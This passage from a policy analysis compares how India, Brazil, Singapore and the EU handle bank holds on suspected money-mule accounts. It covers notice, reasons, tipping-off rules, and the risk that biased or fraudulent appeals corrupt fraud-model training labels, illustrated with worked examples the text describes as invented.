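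A shared directory makes correction easier. When a provider withdraws its marker, every other provider stops seeing it, whereas the Thai doctor with nine frozen accounts may have needed several decisions to unfreeze them. But the withdrawal does not correct models already trained on the marker or reopen accounts that other providers closed because of it. The customer also has to persuade the provider that made the accusation to admit a mistake.

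### Four sets of rules compared

Singapore and the European Union divide the decision differently. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe is about to send money to a scammer. The Act protects victims who will not believe the warnings, while the police freeze suspected mule accounts under other powers. Gupta makes the same distinction in contrasting the Act with India's procedure.

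European payment law, mainly the second Payment Services Directive until the new regulation applies, lets a provider block a card or payment app if it suspects fraud. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also gives people rights against significant decisions made without human involvement. Neither law contains a procedure designed for suspected money mules, and banks often freeze their accounts under anti-money-laundering law instead.

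| | India, hold (by July 2027) | Brazil, fraud marker | Singapore, restriction order | European Union, payment block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank, with senior approval | The customer's payment provider | The police | The payment provider |
| Notice | Promptly by digital message, otherwise by the end of the next working day | – | Police normally try to dissuade the person first | Before the block if possible, otherwise immediately after |
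| Reasons | Yes, with the steps for removal and an officer's contact details | – | The suspected scam | Yes, unless security or another law prevents it |
| Time limit | 31st day after the police report, subject to the bank's checks | Seven days to decide a contest, five years for the marker | 30 days, which police can extend up to five times | No fixed limit, but the block must end when its reasons do |
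| Reach | The suspect sum or the whole account | All Pix payments at the responsible provider, with the marker visible to others | Transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, normally at seven major banks | The card, app or other payment instrument |
| Outside review | Police, the home ministry's module, courts | – | Commissioner of Police | Dispute bodies, data protection authorities, courts |

Zeimarani and colleagues do not describe Brazil's rules on notice, reasons or outside review, so those cells in the table are blank. A mistaken restriction order in Singapore is an unusual kind of error. It stops someone from sending their own money, but the police do not accuse them of anything, and they can ask for money for living expenses.

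India and Singapore differ most in who decides first. In Singapore, police must approve each restriction. They can look at evidence from several banks, but they could hardly approve tens of thousands of holds a week. India lets banks act at once and brings in the police afterwards. The backlog in Durg district suggests that Indian police may have little time for each report. Under the new directions, the account holder benefits if the police don't respond, because a bank whose own checks are satisfactory needs an instruction from an authority to continue a hold past the 31st day.

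### How much a reason tells each side

Indian banks will have to give reasons, but a reason can be vague or exact. How useful it is to a customer and how useful it is to a fraud network do not rise together:

| What the notice reveals | Use to an honest trader | Use to a fraud network |
|---|---|---|
| That a hold exists | Very little | It knows to abandon the account |
| The payment in question, with its date and amount | She can find the invoice or the buyer | Little, since it knows which payments it stole |
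| The suspicious behaviour, such as money leaving quickly | She can explain how her business works | It learns what to change |
| The model's features and threshold | Hardly anything more | It can test a disguise without risking an account |

Naming the payment gives the shopkeeper most of what she needs for her challenge and reveals almost nothing to the network except how far along the chain the authorities have traced the money. A bank has to leave out the victim's identity, because mules could otherwise pressure the victim to withdraw the complaint.

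This works only when a particular payment caused the hold. When a classifier scores an account's conduct over three months, there may be no single payment to point to, and the bank has to describe the behaviour or say nothing useful. The hardest case is an account flagged before any victim complained, which is also where early detection is most useful.

A simple calculation suggests how much a bank gains by not disclosing why it froze an account. Suppose a model freezes accounts because of one of eight possible warning signs, and a replacement account costs 10,000, as in the earlier example. A network that gets no reason and corrects one sign at a time loses an account after each wrong guess, which averages 3.5 accounts, or 35,000, before it finds the right sign. If it corrects half of the remaining signs at each step, it loses 1.5 accounts on average, or 15,000. A notice that names the sign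 saves the network that money. Both amounts are less than the 50,000 that a single successful transfer brings in.

Real models combine many signs, which makes the search harder. The laboratory attack FRAUD-RLA, which learned only from refusals, got few simulated frauds past a random forest but nearly all of them past a neural network. Secrecy may therefore protect a strong model for much longer than the calculation implies but do very little for a weak one. Nobody has measured how much faster a real network adapts when banks explain their holds.

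The honest trader in the same example has one account and cannot run experiments. If the operator gives no reason, she would have to answer eight possible suspicions within a week, and she might not guess what they were. An operator that keeps the behaviour secret could make up for this by asking specific questions, such as what she sold on 3 August and who delivered it. She can answer these without learning how the model works.

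### Tipping off

Anti-money-laundering laws generally forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the country's financial intelligence unit, because a suspect who knows may move the money or destroy evidence. According to BioCatch, the Indian unit's guidelines aim, among other things, to prevent such tipping-off. Under the September draft, banks would have kept filing these reports alongside the new procedure.

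An Indian bank will therefore have to explain a hold without disclosing that report. It can name the payment and the documents it wants to see. Explaining the hold is harder if the only ground for it is confidential, such as a police inquiry into the whole network. A vague notice would then look much like the notices an unhelpful bank sends to everybody.

Secrecy is also less useful once a hold is in place, because the hold alerts the network whether or not the notice gives a reason. Secrecy matters most while a bank is watching an account without restricting it.

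European payment law lets a provider withhold its reasons where disclosure would compromise security or break another law. But in a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A rejected borrower can use that information to improve their application, but the same information about a fraud model would show fraudsters how to evade it.

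The same ruling offers a partial solution. A firm that considers some of the information a protected secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. In fraud cases, an independent reviewer could examine the score, the features and any confidential report, while the customer receives only the questions. The reviewer's workload would be the main obstacle, because a food vendor can run out of stock in three days, while legal cases can take months.

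In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another firm relies on it heavily. This could apply to the company that scores payments for the digital euro if providers almost always followed its scores, even though they are formally free to overrule them. A customer would then have a claim against the scorer as well as the provider. However, EU law allows countries to authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud if they provide suitable safeguards.

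### Appeals as a source of labels

A successful appeal gives a bank a confirmed false alarm, which its model rarely receives. This partly corrects the selective labels problem, because the bank learns that an account it had stopped was legitimate. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of customers subject to holds.

The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 held accounts, 400 of which belong to honest people. Holders of established accounts usually appeal, while holders of new or little-used ones often do not, perhaps because they missed the notice or could not spare a day. A few mules appeal with false documents and win.

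| Account holders | Held | Cleared on appeal | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, established accounts | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Honest, new or little-used accounts | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Mules | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

If the bank labels everyone it did not clear as a mule, 180 of its 750 mule labels, or 24%, are wrong. Most of those mistakes concern new and little-used accounts, so the next model would probably flag more such accounts. Their holders would again appeal less often, so the records would seem to confirm the model. Appeals would then make the model more accurate for customers who know how to use them, but less accurate for the rest.

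The bank could avoid this by leaving silent cases unlabeled. The same applies to an account that an Indian bank releases on the 31st day because no order has come. The police may have found the holder innocent, or they may not have opened the file. Leaving these cases unlabeled loses some data but avoids training the model to treat a backlog as evidence.

Successful appeals by mules are the more deliberate threat. Lunghi and colleagues thought that outsiders could hardly corrupt a payment model's training data. Appeals would make it easier. In the example, 30 false appeals are 12% of all cleared cases. The danger is greatest for a model trained only on investigators' findings, like the one that helped most on European card payments, because 30 false labels have far more effect among a few hundred cases than among millions.

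Such an attack would need several frozen accounts, forged invoices and reviewers who believe them. Staged sales or a corrupt bank employee would make it easier. The investigations include no example of a network that appealed to mislead a model. A network would have a simpler motive for appealing, to get its money back, and could corrupt the labels without intending to.

### Releasing the money before trusting the label

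An appeal now decides both whether to release the money and whether to label the account honest in the model's training data, but a bank can separate the two decisions. It could release a small sum on a plausible explanation, since a mistake would lose little money, and wait for stronger evidence before labeling the account honest. In Brazil, where victims have 80 days to contest a payment, a provider might keep a cleared account out of the training data for that long. Victims' complaints during that time would expose many false appeals, though not those where nobody complained.

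Evidence in a challenge should come from a source the account holder does not control. A supplier, a delivery company or a tax record can confirm a sale more reliably than an invoice the holder wrote. This will not always work, because some honest businesses will refuse to cooperate, as the Delhi firm did when asked for its clients' records, and many street vendors have no such records. For small sums, a bank might do better to accept weaker proof and not use the case for training.

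Networks could also win many appeals with the same story. Banks could count linked appeals, such as those that share a device or a supplier, as a single case in the training data. That would limit the damage from any one network, though honest traders in the same market might also share a supplier.

A bank could check the procedure by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of cleared and uncleared cases without knowing the first decision. It could then estimate how often it wrongly clears a case and how often it wrongly leaves one uncleared. The bank would have to seek out people who never replied, which takes more effort than reading appeals. In the example, a bank that counted only successful appeals would conclude that 25% of its holds were wrong, when the true figure was 40%.

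No published trial has tested any of these options. Thailand's four-hour release target comes closest to a test of faster review, but the authorities have not published any results. A regulator could randomly assign customers to receive either a general notice or one that names the payment, then compare the number of successful appeals and later fraud reports in each group. This comparison would not detect a network that learned from one account's notice and changed all its other accounts.

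India will soon have better records of holds, because the new directions require banks to keep the dates and reasons for every hold and release, along with their correspondence with customers and police, for five years. Webindia123 and Business Standard do not mention a duty to publish totals, but the central bank could collect them in a common form, broken down by type of account and by whether the customer replied. A hold placed at the end of September 2027 should normally reach its 31st day by mid-November, so figures for the first three months could be ready before the end of that year.
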